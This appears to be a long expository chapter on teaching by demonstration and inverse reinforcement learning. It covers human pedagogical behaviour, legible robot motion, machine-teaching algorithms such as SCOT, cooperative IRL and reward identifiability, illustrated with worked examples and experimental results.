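The model comes from research on teaching by example. Someone who draws even numbers at random from a fixed set, putting each one back, is as likely to draw 2, 2 and 2 as 2, 18 and 202. A teacher would choose 2, 18 and 202, because a pupil who saw only 2s might think the lesson was about the number 2.

In the model, the teacher imagines an observer who uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the teacher is just doing the task. Write $P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid \tau)$ for the probability that this observer would give to the true reward function $R$ after seeing trajectory $\tau$. The teacher picks trajectories in proportion to a power of that probability:

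$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid \tau)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\tau'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid \tau')^{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, the teacher chooses at random. As it grows, the teacher settles on whichever trajectory would convince the observer most.

In the park, the robot's probability for "acceptable" was 0.91 after a walk over the grass and 0.34 after a walk on the pavement. With $\alpha = 2$, we square these to get 0.83 and 0.12, so a walker who finds grass acceptable crosses it with probability $0.83/(0.83 + 0.12)$, or 0.87. The same calculation for a walker who dislikes grass gives 0.02.

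| How the walker chooses | Crosses if grass is acceptable | Crosses if it is not | Average bits per walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just walking | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Showing, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Showing, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Showing, $\alpha = 4$ | 0.98 | Below 0.001 | 0.93 |

The last column assumes the robot knows how the walker is choosing. With $\alpha = 2$, one walk then conveys about three times as much as it would if the walker weren't teaching.

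The row for $\alpha = 1$ looks wrong because a walker who dislikes grass crosses it 12% of the time when teaching, but only 5% of the time otherwise. This happens because the formula depends only on what the observer will believe, with no penalty to the teacher for stepping on hated grass or walking in circles. Someone who finds grass acceptable could cross the lawn three times and raise the odds from 10:1 to 1,000:1, if the robot treated the crossings as independent.

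Ho and colleagues limited the length of such trajectories and excluded any that a person doing the task would almost never produce. A reviewer of their draft was dissatisfied that the model needed a preference for short sequences to match what people did.

### Three goals on a grid

Ho and colleagues' first experiment used a small grid with three possible goals. On each round, participants saw on screen which goal held the reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, while others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

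One goal lay above and to the right of the start, so a participant could go up and then right, or right and then up. Someone heading for a different goal might also go right first, so the model predicts that a teacher will tend to go up first. Ho and colleagues analysed data from 59 people, who made three trips to each of the two goals where the model predicted a difference. Those who were showing took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

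The route mattered even though the partner would see which goal the person reached, which is a little surprising. Ho and colleagues proved, for a smaller grid with two goals, that the route can still provide some evidence if the observer allows for mistakes. Suppose people heading for X reach it by an outer or an inner route 48% of the time each, and people heading for Y end up at X by mistake 1% of the time by the outer route and 3% by the inner one. Seeing the outer route then raises the probability that X was the goal to $0.48/0.49$, or 98%, compared with 94% for the inner route. With a difference this small, a teacher would need a high $\alpha$ to prefer the outer route by much.

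The participants who were showing also differed from the others on the way to the third goal, where the model had predicted no difference. They made an average of 0.83 trips with more than one change of direction, compared with 0.26 for the others. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal that they were heading "directly" for the goal, which is hard to do on a grid without diagonal moves. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the data.

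The experiment measured only what the teachers did. Another reviewer reasonably asked whether the clearer routes had helped anyone to learn.

### Making the goal clear early

The participants may have been trying to reveal the goal before they reached it. Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't reward this, because it scores a trajectory as a whole. Earlier work on robots, in which a person has to understand the robot's motion, does take it into account. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes *predictable* motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets the observer work out the goal quickly.

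Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer as asking how efficient the movement so far would be for each possible goal. If all goals are equally likely at first, the probability of a goal is roughly proportional to

$$\exp(\text{shortest distance from the start} - \text{distance moved} - \text{distance left})$$

with distance standing in for whatever cost the observer expects the robot to minimise. Suppose a robot's hand starts 10 units from each of two bottles and reaches for the one on the right. Halfway along a straight path it is 5 units from that bottle and 6.1 from the other, so the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 75%. If the hand swings wide instead, it might be 5.2 and 7 units away after moving the same distance, and the probability would be 86%. The wide path is more legible but less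 predictable.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving point, a robot or a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Their scores, which rewarded quick correct answers, averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, a small effect. Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations, and for the robot the predictable path did no better than the legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to move, all five described something different. One thought it would move one joint at a time, and another that it would grasp the bottle from above.

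Exaggeration also has a limit. In another experiment, the researchers let the point take less and less efficient paths, and legibility improved at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the point was heading for neither goal. The model couldn't predict this because it didn't include "neither" as a possibility. A human teacher who exaggerates could have the same problem if the learner is considering more possibilities than the teacher realises.

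Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and found that it improved their performance and made the collaboration more fluent.

### Showing which tiles are safe

Ho and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the problem of conveying preferences, because the observer had to use what they learned somewhere else. Participants crossed a grid to a yellow goal. White tiles were safe, while orange, purple and blue tiles were each either safe or dangerous. Participants lost 2 points for stepping on a dangerous tile. The three colours gave eight possible reward functions, and each participant practised learning all eight before the main task.

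The researchers then told everyone which colours were safe. They told some participants that a partner would watch their route and use it to cross a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their bonus. They analysed data from 58 people, 29 in each group.

| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
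| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |

People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing how to do it visited several safe colours, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles, and went back and forth between them. Those showing it won just as many points.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. The experiment shows that people will take extra steps to teach when doing so adds only a little time, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to teach.

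Ho and colleagues also gave the trajectories to an existing algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, which assumes the person is just doing the task and looks for the reward function that makes the trajectory most probable. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards when people were showing, even though the assumption was wrong in that case. The same was true of trajectories generated by the two models.

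It probably helped that the researchers didn't let the algorithm assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. The algorithm could therefore explain a walk back and forth over purple tiles only by inferring that purple was safe or nearly so. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that the person liked purple. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) warns that standard algorithms treat demonstrations of this kind as suboptimal.

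### Is showing just noisier behaviour?

A reviewer of Ho and colleagues' draft suggested that random wandering might explain why the showing model fitted those participants better, since someone who wanders at random will also visit more colours and retrace their steps. In the published version, the researchers allowed the ordinary planning model any amount of noise, and the showing model still fitted better.

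This comparison gave the showing model an advantage because it had four adjustable settings and the ordinary model had only one. The researchers also chose the settings separately for each reward function, and the best value of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to 20 among people who were showing. It's hard to believe that how hard people try to teach varies twentyfold depending on which colours are safe.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, reanalysed the same 58 people with a better model and a stricter test. The new model puts the teacher's own rewards back in. The teacher plans for the state of the world $s$ and for the observer's beliefs $b$ together, and values each action at

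$$Q(s,b,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + \kappa\,\big(b'(R) - b(R)\big) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',b',a')\Big]$$

Here $b(R)$ and $b'(R)$ are the probabilities that the observer assigns to the truth before and after the action. The number $\kappa$ measures how much the teacher cares about being understood. If it is zero, the teacher is just doing the task.

Suppose that in the park $\kappa$ equals the penalty for walking on disliked grass, and the walker is as reliable as before. Someone who finds grass acceptable now crosses it 84% of the time, and someone who dislikes it does so 1% of the time. The oddity in the earlier table disappears because the person who dislikes grass has two reasons to avoid it. The walker also has little reason to walk in circles. The first crossing raises the robot's probability for "acceptable" by 0.41 and the second by only 0.08, so even a small penalty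 per crossing soon makes the walker stop.

In the stricter test, including the desire to teach improved the fit for people who were showing the task by more than extra settings would by chance ($p < 10^{-39}$), so random wandering is a poor explanation for their behaviour. The improvement was not significant for people who were just doing the task ($p = 0.15$).

The average estimate of $\kappa$ was 5.3 points for people who were showing. The observer starts with eight equally likely candidates, so convincing the observer completely would be worth about 4.6 points, slightly more than the points lost by stepping on two dangerous tiles. But the average estimate was 2.6 even for people doing the task, whom nobody had asked to teach, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much people care about convincing the observer.

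### When teaching is risky

*Communication in Action* also describes an experiment in which people could lose points by teaching. Eighty new participants had to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green tiles sometimes threw them two squares forward instead of one. This happened three-quarters of the time in rounds where the green tiles were "strong" and a quarter of the time in rounds where they were "weak". The 41 participants who were showing won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell if the tiles were strong or weak.

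People who were showing jumped more often than people just doing the task, and the odds that a jump put them at risk of landing on red were about 2.7 times as high. Trying to jump over a red tile is informative because it makes sense only for someone who expects the green tile to be strong. The observer can infer this even if the jump fails. The researchers also simulated a teacher whose observer learns only from how far each jump goes, not from what the teacher intended. That teacher jumped more than someone just doing the task, but didn't take more risks. The participants' risky jumps therefore suggest that they expected the observer to think about their intentions.

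They gave up few points, though. Jumping over a red tile from a strong green one meant losing 2.5 points on average, while a correct answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one. The model that included a desire to teach also fitted the people who were just doing this task better than the ordinary model did, so its better fit probably reflected something besides teaching.

### What observers learned

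Ho and colleagues tested whether showing helps observers by having new participants watch the recorded demonstrations. With the coloured tiles, watching someone who had been showing multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 1.5, which would raise accuracy from 80% to 86%. With the green tiles, which 320 people watched, it multiplied the odds by 2.3.

The researchers also told some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. This had a much smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 1.14 for the coloured tiles and making no detectable difference for the green ones.

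A signal that someone means to teach can matter more when the demonstration is ambiguous. *Communication in Action* analyses an earlier experiment in which an adult tidying a table put a block down on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds who had heard the adult say "Look, watch this" explored similar blocks for longer, and tried more often to pick up paperclips with them, than children who had seen the adult do it deliberately but without comment. Without the comment, whether the action seemed deliberate or accidental made no detectable difference. In the paper's model, putting the block on the paperclips looks like a mistake if the adult is only tidying up, but makes sense if the adult wants the child to see what happens.

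### Beyond the grid

These experiments are good evidence that people change what they do when they want to teach, and that the changes help. They are weaker evidence of how well people would teach in ordinary life. The demonstrators were online workers earning small bonuses, such as 2 cents a point in the coloured-tile task. They had also just practised as learners, so they knew which possibilities their partner would be considering. Someone teaching a robot to keep off the lawn may not know whether it is also uncertain about the flower beds.

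A grid also records only which square a person moves to. According to *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching*, people who demonstrate characteristically exaggerate and slow down some of their actions, and make sure that the learner is paying attention. None of these models can represent a teacher who slows down at the edge of the grass and looks round to check that the robot is watching.

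In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) studied a richer task, in which 20 novices taught a real robot arm to pick up and move objects. The robot learned to copy the demonstrations without inferring a reward function. In simulations, every demonstration completed the task, but varying the path, the angle of contact or the timing lowered the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. Consistency was therefore important for this learner, whereas varied demonstrations had helped when people taught which tile colours were safe.

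The novices learned this through guidance rather than practice alone. Ten of them trained with a headset that showed them where to move, how to grip and how fast to go, while the other ten practised just as much without it. The researchers then removed the guidance and trained a separate robot policy on each person's new demonstrations. Policies from the guided group had success rates 63 percentage points higher on average when handling single blocks and 55 points higher on a longer task. Two months later, with no further training, the advantage was still 39 points on average when handling fruit that neither group had used before.

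## Choosing what to demonstrate, and in which surroundings

A teacher has to choose which demonstrations will help the learner understand. Suppose a person is teaching a delivery robot how much they dislike mud. The person loses 1 point for every step and an extra $c$ points for crossing a patch of mud, but the robot doesn't know $c$. The person always takes the route that loses the fewest points. If they walk 2 extra steps to avoid the mud, $c$ must be at least 2. If they cross mud elsewhere rather than walk 4 extra steps around it, $c$ is at most 4. A demonstration in a place where the detour takes 3 extra steps then halves the remaining range, whichever route the person takes.

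A robot that chose the places itself would have to keep halving the range like this. If it knew only that $c$ was between 0 and 1,024, it would need ten choices to narrow the range to a width of 1. The teacher, who already knows that $c$ is, say, 2.6, can narrow it just as far with two demonstrations, using detours of 2 and 3 steps. The robot would learn little from a detour of 50 steps, because almost anyone would cross the mud there.

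### From one number to many

The same reasoning works for any reward function that is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Write $\mu(s,a)$ for the amount of each feature the teacher can expect to meet after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then carrying on as usual, with later amounts discounted. If an optimal teacher takes $a$ when $b$ was available, then

$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \geq 0$$

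In the mud example, the 2-step detour adds two steps and avoids one patch of mud, so $2w_{\text{step}} - w_{\text{mud}} \geq 0$. Since $w_{\text{step}}$ is $-1$, the weight on mud is at most $-2$.

With two weights, the constraint means that the true weights lie on one side of a line through the origin. With more weights, the line becomes a flat boundary, and the region on one side of it is called a *half-space*. Every boundary passes through the origin. Doubling all the weights therefore never breaks a constraint, so the learner can find out how bad mud is compared with walking, but not how bad either is in absolute terms.

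*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) shows that where a demonstration starts affects how much it reveals about the teacher's preferences. Its example is a grid of six cells with the goal in the top left corner, a grey cell next to it and a discount of 0.9. A teacher who starts in the top right corner walks round the grey cell, which implies that the penalty for entering it is at least 2.539 times the penalty for entering a white one. If the same teacher starts elsewhere, the demonstration may show only that grey is no better than white.

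### Finding a small set of demonstrations

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) presents an algorithm that chooses demonstrations for this kind of learner. It draws many random weights and counts how many satisfy all the constraints so far. It then adds the demonstration that would leave the fewest, and repeats. A demonstration never rules out more weights late in the sequence than it would have earlier. Because of this, choosing the best next demonstration each time rules out at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as many weights as the best set of the same size would.

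On one map, where a traveller headed for a single goal over two kinds of terrain, one demonstration was enough. When dark terrain was worse to cross than light, that demonstration started where a short dark route and a long light one were almost equally good. A learner that saw optimal routes from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well on this map, and 8 times as many on another map with two goals.

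Cakmak and Lopes also asked 80 people to choose the demonstrations. The software drew the optimal route from any square, so the participants only had to decide where to start and, on the second map, how many routes to show. Of the 40 who had no help, 5 found an optimal set. The other 40 read short advice to show every kind of terrain and to choose places where the alternatives are also good, because a learner gains little from a route if the alternatives are obviously bad. Seventeen of them found an optimal set.

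The advice made a statistically significant difference to what the learner could infer in only one of the four tasks. In that task, the share of candidate weights not ruled out fell from 54% to 30% on average, while the best demonstration would have left 0.06%. Some people had assumed that the longest route would teach the most.

Brown and Niekum found a flaw in the algorithm itself. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the two constraints together require their values to be exactly equal. Weights that satisfy an exact equation fill no volume, just as a line has no area, so the algorithm stops as if no candidates were left, even though a whole line or plane of them may remain.

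Brown and Niekum's own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), doesn't measure volume. It aims for the exact set of weights that make the teacher's whole policy optimal:

1. Work out the teacher's policy and the feature amounts $\mu(s,a)$ for every action.
2. List every half-space constraint that the policy implies.
3. Delete any constraint that follows from the others.
4. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting point and note which of the remaining constraints each one implies.
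5. Keep picking the demonstration that adds the most new constraints, until none is missing.

If a park has detours of 1, 2, 4 and 7 steps and $c$ is 2.6, the policy implies that $c$ is at least 1, at least 2, at most 4 and at most 7. Step 3 deletes the first and last of these, so two demonstrations are enough. The last step is a version of the *set cover* problem, which is like hiring the fewest interpreters who together speak every language on a list.

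Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state:

| Method | Demonstrations | Wrong actions by the learner | Time to choose (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 |
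| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method used fewer demonstrations only because it stopped too early.

Brown and Niekum state the same guarantee for SCOT, a factor of $1 - 1/e$, provided the demonstrations contain no errors. If the smallest sufficient set has ten demonstrations, SCOT's first ten cover at least 63% of the constraints. Covering all of them may take more than ten. The standard limit for this way of solving set cover is $1 + \ln m$ times the smallest number, where $m$ is the number of constraints, so with 20 constraints SCOT might use up to four times as many demonstrations as necessary.

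A more basic limitation is that SCOT needs the teacher's weights before it can start, and anyone who could write those down could give them directly to the learner. SCOT is still a useful benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. In 100 random grids, a learner that asked about the states where it was least sure of the right action did no better than one that asked at random. A learner that asked about the states where its current best guess risked the largest loss came close to SCOT.

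### Adapting to the learner

SCOT chooses all its demonstrations in advance, whereas a driving instructor watches the pupil and practises whatever went wrong. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied teaching of this kind. In each round the teacher checks the learner's current policy and gives one demonstration. The learner compares it with what it would have done from the same starting point, and adjusts its weights $\lambda$ towards the features that the demonstration contained more of:

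$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,\big(\mu_{\text{demonstration}} - \mu_{\text{learner}}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A teacher who can see $\lambda_t$ picks the demonstration that will bring the next weights closest to the right ones. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed to bring the learner's return within $\epsilon$ of the teacher's grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. So each tenfold reduction in error takes about the same number of extra demonstrations. The result assumes that some available demonstration always pushes the weights in nearly the right direction, that the learner's reward function can express a good enough policy, and that the teacher knows which weights to aim for.

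Human teachers can't see a learner's weights, but they can test its performance. The second method tests the learner every few rounds, then demonstrates the task with the largest gap between the learner's return and the teacher's. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried it in a driving simulator with a learner that could already avoid cars and stones. The teacher mostly chose roads with grass, pedestrians or a lane reserved for cars with several passengers, and the learner improved much faster than it did with randomly chosen roads. On roads with the reserved lane, the learner did even better than it did with the teacher who could see its weights, because that teacher was trying to correct the weights rather than the driving.

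### When the best action is a poor lesson

So far the teacher has chosen where to start and then acted optimally. It can be better to act suboptimally on purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a game for two players, a human and a robot. The game has:

- states $S$, and separate sets of actions $A^H$ and $A^R$ for the human and the robot;
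- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which depend on what both of them do;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ with a parameter $\theta$ that only the human can see;
- a prior over the starting state and $\theta$, which both know, and a discount $\gamma$.

Both players receive the same reward, the human's. A robot that learns someone wants coffee therefore tries to get it for them, rather than wanting coffee itself. The human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn without being told to, because both gain when the robot understands $\theta$.

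Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of making office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects the human to ignore it would infer that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

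One of each is the better choice whenever

$$1 + 50 \geq 92(1 - \theta) \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + 50 \geq 92\,\theta$$

which means for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ was exactly 0.5.

The gain is large here because the robot makes many more items than the human. If the robot, like the human, could make only two items, the human would have little reason to sacrifice anything. A teacher should therefore put more effort into a demonstration when the learner will act on it many times.

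Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea with simulated teachers on a grid. The teacher moved first, and the robot then started from a random position and acted alone. An expert teacher went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. An instructive teacher picked the trajectory $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

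The first term is the reward the teacher collects. The second penalizes the teacher for departing from $\phi_\theta$, the average feature amounts that the robot would expect from someone with the true $\theta$. In the illustrated example, this teacher visited both high-reward areas, and the robot estimated the rewards across the whole map much more accurately. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, robots did better on all three measures when they learned from the instructive teacher.

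The instructive teacher did best with a robot that expected some mistakes but not random behaviour. If the robot expects perfection, many values of $\theta$ would lead to the same trajectory, so the teacher has no way to signal which is right.

Solving these games exactly was impractical at first, because the number of joint plans to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible values of $\theta$. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that exponential factor and allowed for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human still taught and the robot treated the human's actions as teaching. These solutions assume that the human and robot have coordinated in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible in reality.

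### Changing the surroundings

Even a person and a learner who coordinate perfectly may leave the reward function undetermined because, as *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, the game takes place in a single environment. One remedy is to let the learner observe the person in other environments.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that new environments can remove from the ambiguity that they can't. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change behaviour in any environment, so new environments can't remove this ambiguity. They can remove other kinds. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to X, which often leads through Y. These paths don't show whether the agent cares about Y. But if someone moves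 the walls so that X is 11 steps away and Y only 4, and the agent goes to Y, then Y must be worth something to it, and the distances show roughly how much compared with X.

An experimenter who could build any environment at all would need surprisingly few. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in one or move to its partner. Each round halves the candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.
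2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. Raise or lower $\alpha$, halving the range each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent.

The gambles in all the states can run at the same time. With 1,000 states, the first stage takes about 20 environments, and 7 more determine every reward to within 1% of the difference between the best and worst rewards. An experimenter couldn't do this with a person, because it would require changing where each of the person's actions leads. The procedure also assumes that the agent is optimal, that its rewards depend only on the state, and that the experimenter sees its entire policy.

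Amin and Singh propose that an experimenter with a limited choice of environments pick the one that would rule out the most reward functions even in its least informative outcome. They tried this in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes chosen this way, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27. With randomly generated mazes it was 0.97 at best. With a single maze it was above 5, or half the value of the best square, even for the best of many attempts.

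*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a learner can work out a noisily rational teacher's whole reward function, up to an added constant, from the teacher's choices in two environments, if the environments differ enough. One environment leaves one unknown number per state. A second adds another unknown per state, but both sets of choices must come from the same reward function, which gives one equation for every state and action. With 100 states and four actions, that is 400 equations for 200 unknowns. The learner can also find the scale of the reward function if it knows how noisy the teacher is.

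A change in the discount can have the same effect. Take the traveller who might like station B for itself or might only be changing trains there. With a discount of 0.9, both reward functions put the trip 5 points ahead of staying at home. If a new timetable makes the wait at B so long that the discount falls to 0.5, the trip is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ with the goal-only reward and $4.5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7$ with the split reward, while staying at home is still worth 4. With $\beta = 1$, the traveller would go 73% of the time with the goal-only reward and 95% with the split reward, so the learner can tell the two rewards apart. It still can't tell whether the same bonus has been added to both options at A.

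*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when a second environment doesn't help the learner identify the true reward function. This happens when one set of potentials in the first environment and another set in the second both turn the true reward function into the same false one, because the false one then fits everything the learner has seen.

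Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Write $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for the tables of transition probabilities under action $a$ in the two environments, and $I$ for the identity matrix. Stack one row of blocks for each action. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

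$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_n} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_n} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

The rank is the number of independent equations, and the constant accounts for the missing 1. The test also works for three or more environments. It is easier to pass if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, because there are fewer reward functions to tell apart.

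Rolland and colleagues proved that a learner can't identify the reward function, however many environments it sees, if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does. For example, if nobody in an office can control the temperature, someone who loves warm days may behave exactly like someone who doesn't care. The ambiguity matters only once a machine can control the temperature.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations barely differ from one another, small errors in the observed frequencies can become large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues note that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, and give a separate condition for when those probabilities are only estimates.

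All of these results also assume that the person has the same reward function everywhere. That is reasonable for a commuter with a new timetable, but less so for someone who is frugal at home and generous on holiday. A learner that combined observations from home and holiday would be trying to infer a single reward function that the person doesn't have.

### How a well-chosen set can still fail

Even demonstrations that are ideal in theory can fail if the learner can't represent what the teacher cares about. In Kamalaruban and colleagues' simulator, one teacher preferred to drive in the reserved lane except when police were there. The learner could only add up a separate weight for each feature, so it couldn't represent that exception. The adaptive teacher kept demonstrating the roads where the exception mattered, because the learner was failing on them, but the learner didn't improve. Overall,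 it did worse than with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when the researchers gave the learner a reward function that could combine features. A human teacher would probably have given up on those roads sooner, but might not have guessed why the demonstrations weren't working.

A teacher can also be wrong about how the learner treats mistakes. Close choices are most informative for a learner that expects perfection, as Brown and Niekum's test learner nearly did, with a $\beta$ of 100. Suppose instead that the robot in the mud example assumes a $\beta$ of 1. The teacher, for whom $c$ is 2.6, takes the 2-step detour and gains 0.6 points. The robot thinks that someone for whom $c$ was 1.4 might easily have done the same by mistake, so the odds in favour of 2.6 rise by a factor of only $e^{0.6}$, or 1.8. It would take five such demonstrations to reach 20 to 1, and more if the robot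 suspected that the teacher was acting from habit. For this robot, the teacher should include some detours where the choice is less close. It is worse for the teacher to assume wrongly that the robot allows for mistakes, because a robot that expects perfection may never recover from a single slip by the teacher.

Finally, a set of demonstrations that is sufficient in one environment can be inadequate in another. SCOT guarantees only that the learner will act correctly in the environment where the demonstrations were given. In a park where every detour takes either 2 or 4 steps, two demonstrations are enough for the robot to act correctly, and it may settle on a $c$ of 3.5. If it does, then in another park where the detour takes 3 steps, it will walk round mud that its teacher would have crossed.

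## Whether the learner should assume that it is being taught

When the robot in the park sees someone take the pavement, it can't tell whether they are walking home or teaching it to keep off the grass. A *literal* learner assumes people are just doing the task, while a *pedagogic* learner assumes they are choosing their actions to teach a literal learner.

A literal robot that sees one pavement walk gives "grass is acceptable" a probability of 0.34. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted to teach it that grass was acceptable would probably have crossed the lawn. With $\alpha = 2$, a teaching walker takes the pavement 12.6% of the time if grass is acceptable and 98.1% of the time if it isn't, so the pedagogic robot's probability is $0.126/(0.126 + 0.981)$, or 0.11.

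| What the robot sees | "Acceptable", literal robot | "Acceptable", pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| One walk over the grass | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| One walk on the pavement | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two independent walks on the pavement | 0.22 | 0.02 |

If the walker wasn't trying to teach, the pedagogic robot is overconfident. Someone who doesn't mind grass will take the pavement twice in a row a quarter of the time, and the robot will then be 98% sure that they mind it. The opposite mistake is milder, because a literal robot that watches a teacher draws the right conclusion but too weakly.

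### The case for reading actions as messages

People interpret each other's words pedagogically all the time. Ho and colleagues give the example of a friend who says "I ate some of the pizza". You infer that some is left, because a friend who had eaten it all would have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic, so many papers call a pedagogic learner "pragmatic".

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built such a learner for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward. The human is noisily rational, but the value of an action now depends on the robot's belief $b$ and its action $a_R$:

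$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big)$$

The robot uses the same formula for the likelihood in Bayes' rule. This human has no separate wish to be understood and teaches only because a well-informed robot is more useful.

The definition is circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the interpretation depends on the value. Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) instead uses a single round of reasoning, in which the robot assumes that the human is teaching a literal robot and responds accordingly. For the class of problems the paper considers, this is enough to reach an optimal equilibrium.

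Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in a simulated kitchen. In one example the human wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad. The human does nothing for a turn. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pedagogic robot infers that the human wants soup and helps to make it. A literal robot that sees the same actions doesn't infer this.

With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

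| How reliably the human chooses | Human doesn't teach, robot literal | Human teaches, robot pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

These are large gains, but the human and the robot both change between the two columns, so it isn't clear which change helped. Malik and colleagues also found that the literal pair failed up to half the time in a similar kitchen where the pedagogic pair always succeeded. They then mixed the pairs. These are the success rates for robots that expected a perfectly rational human:

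| Human | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, without mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, with mistakes | 97% | 96% |
| Doesn't teach, makes no mistakes | 70% | 74% |
| Doesn't teach, makes mistakes | 38% | 36% |

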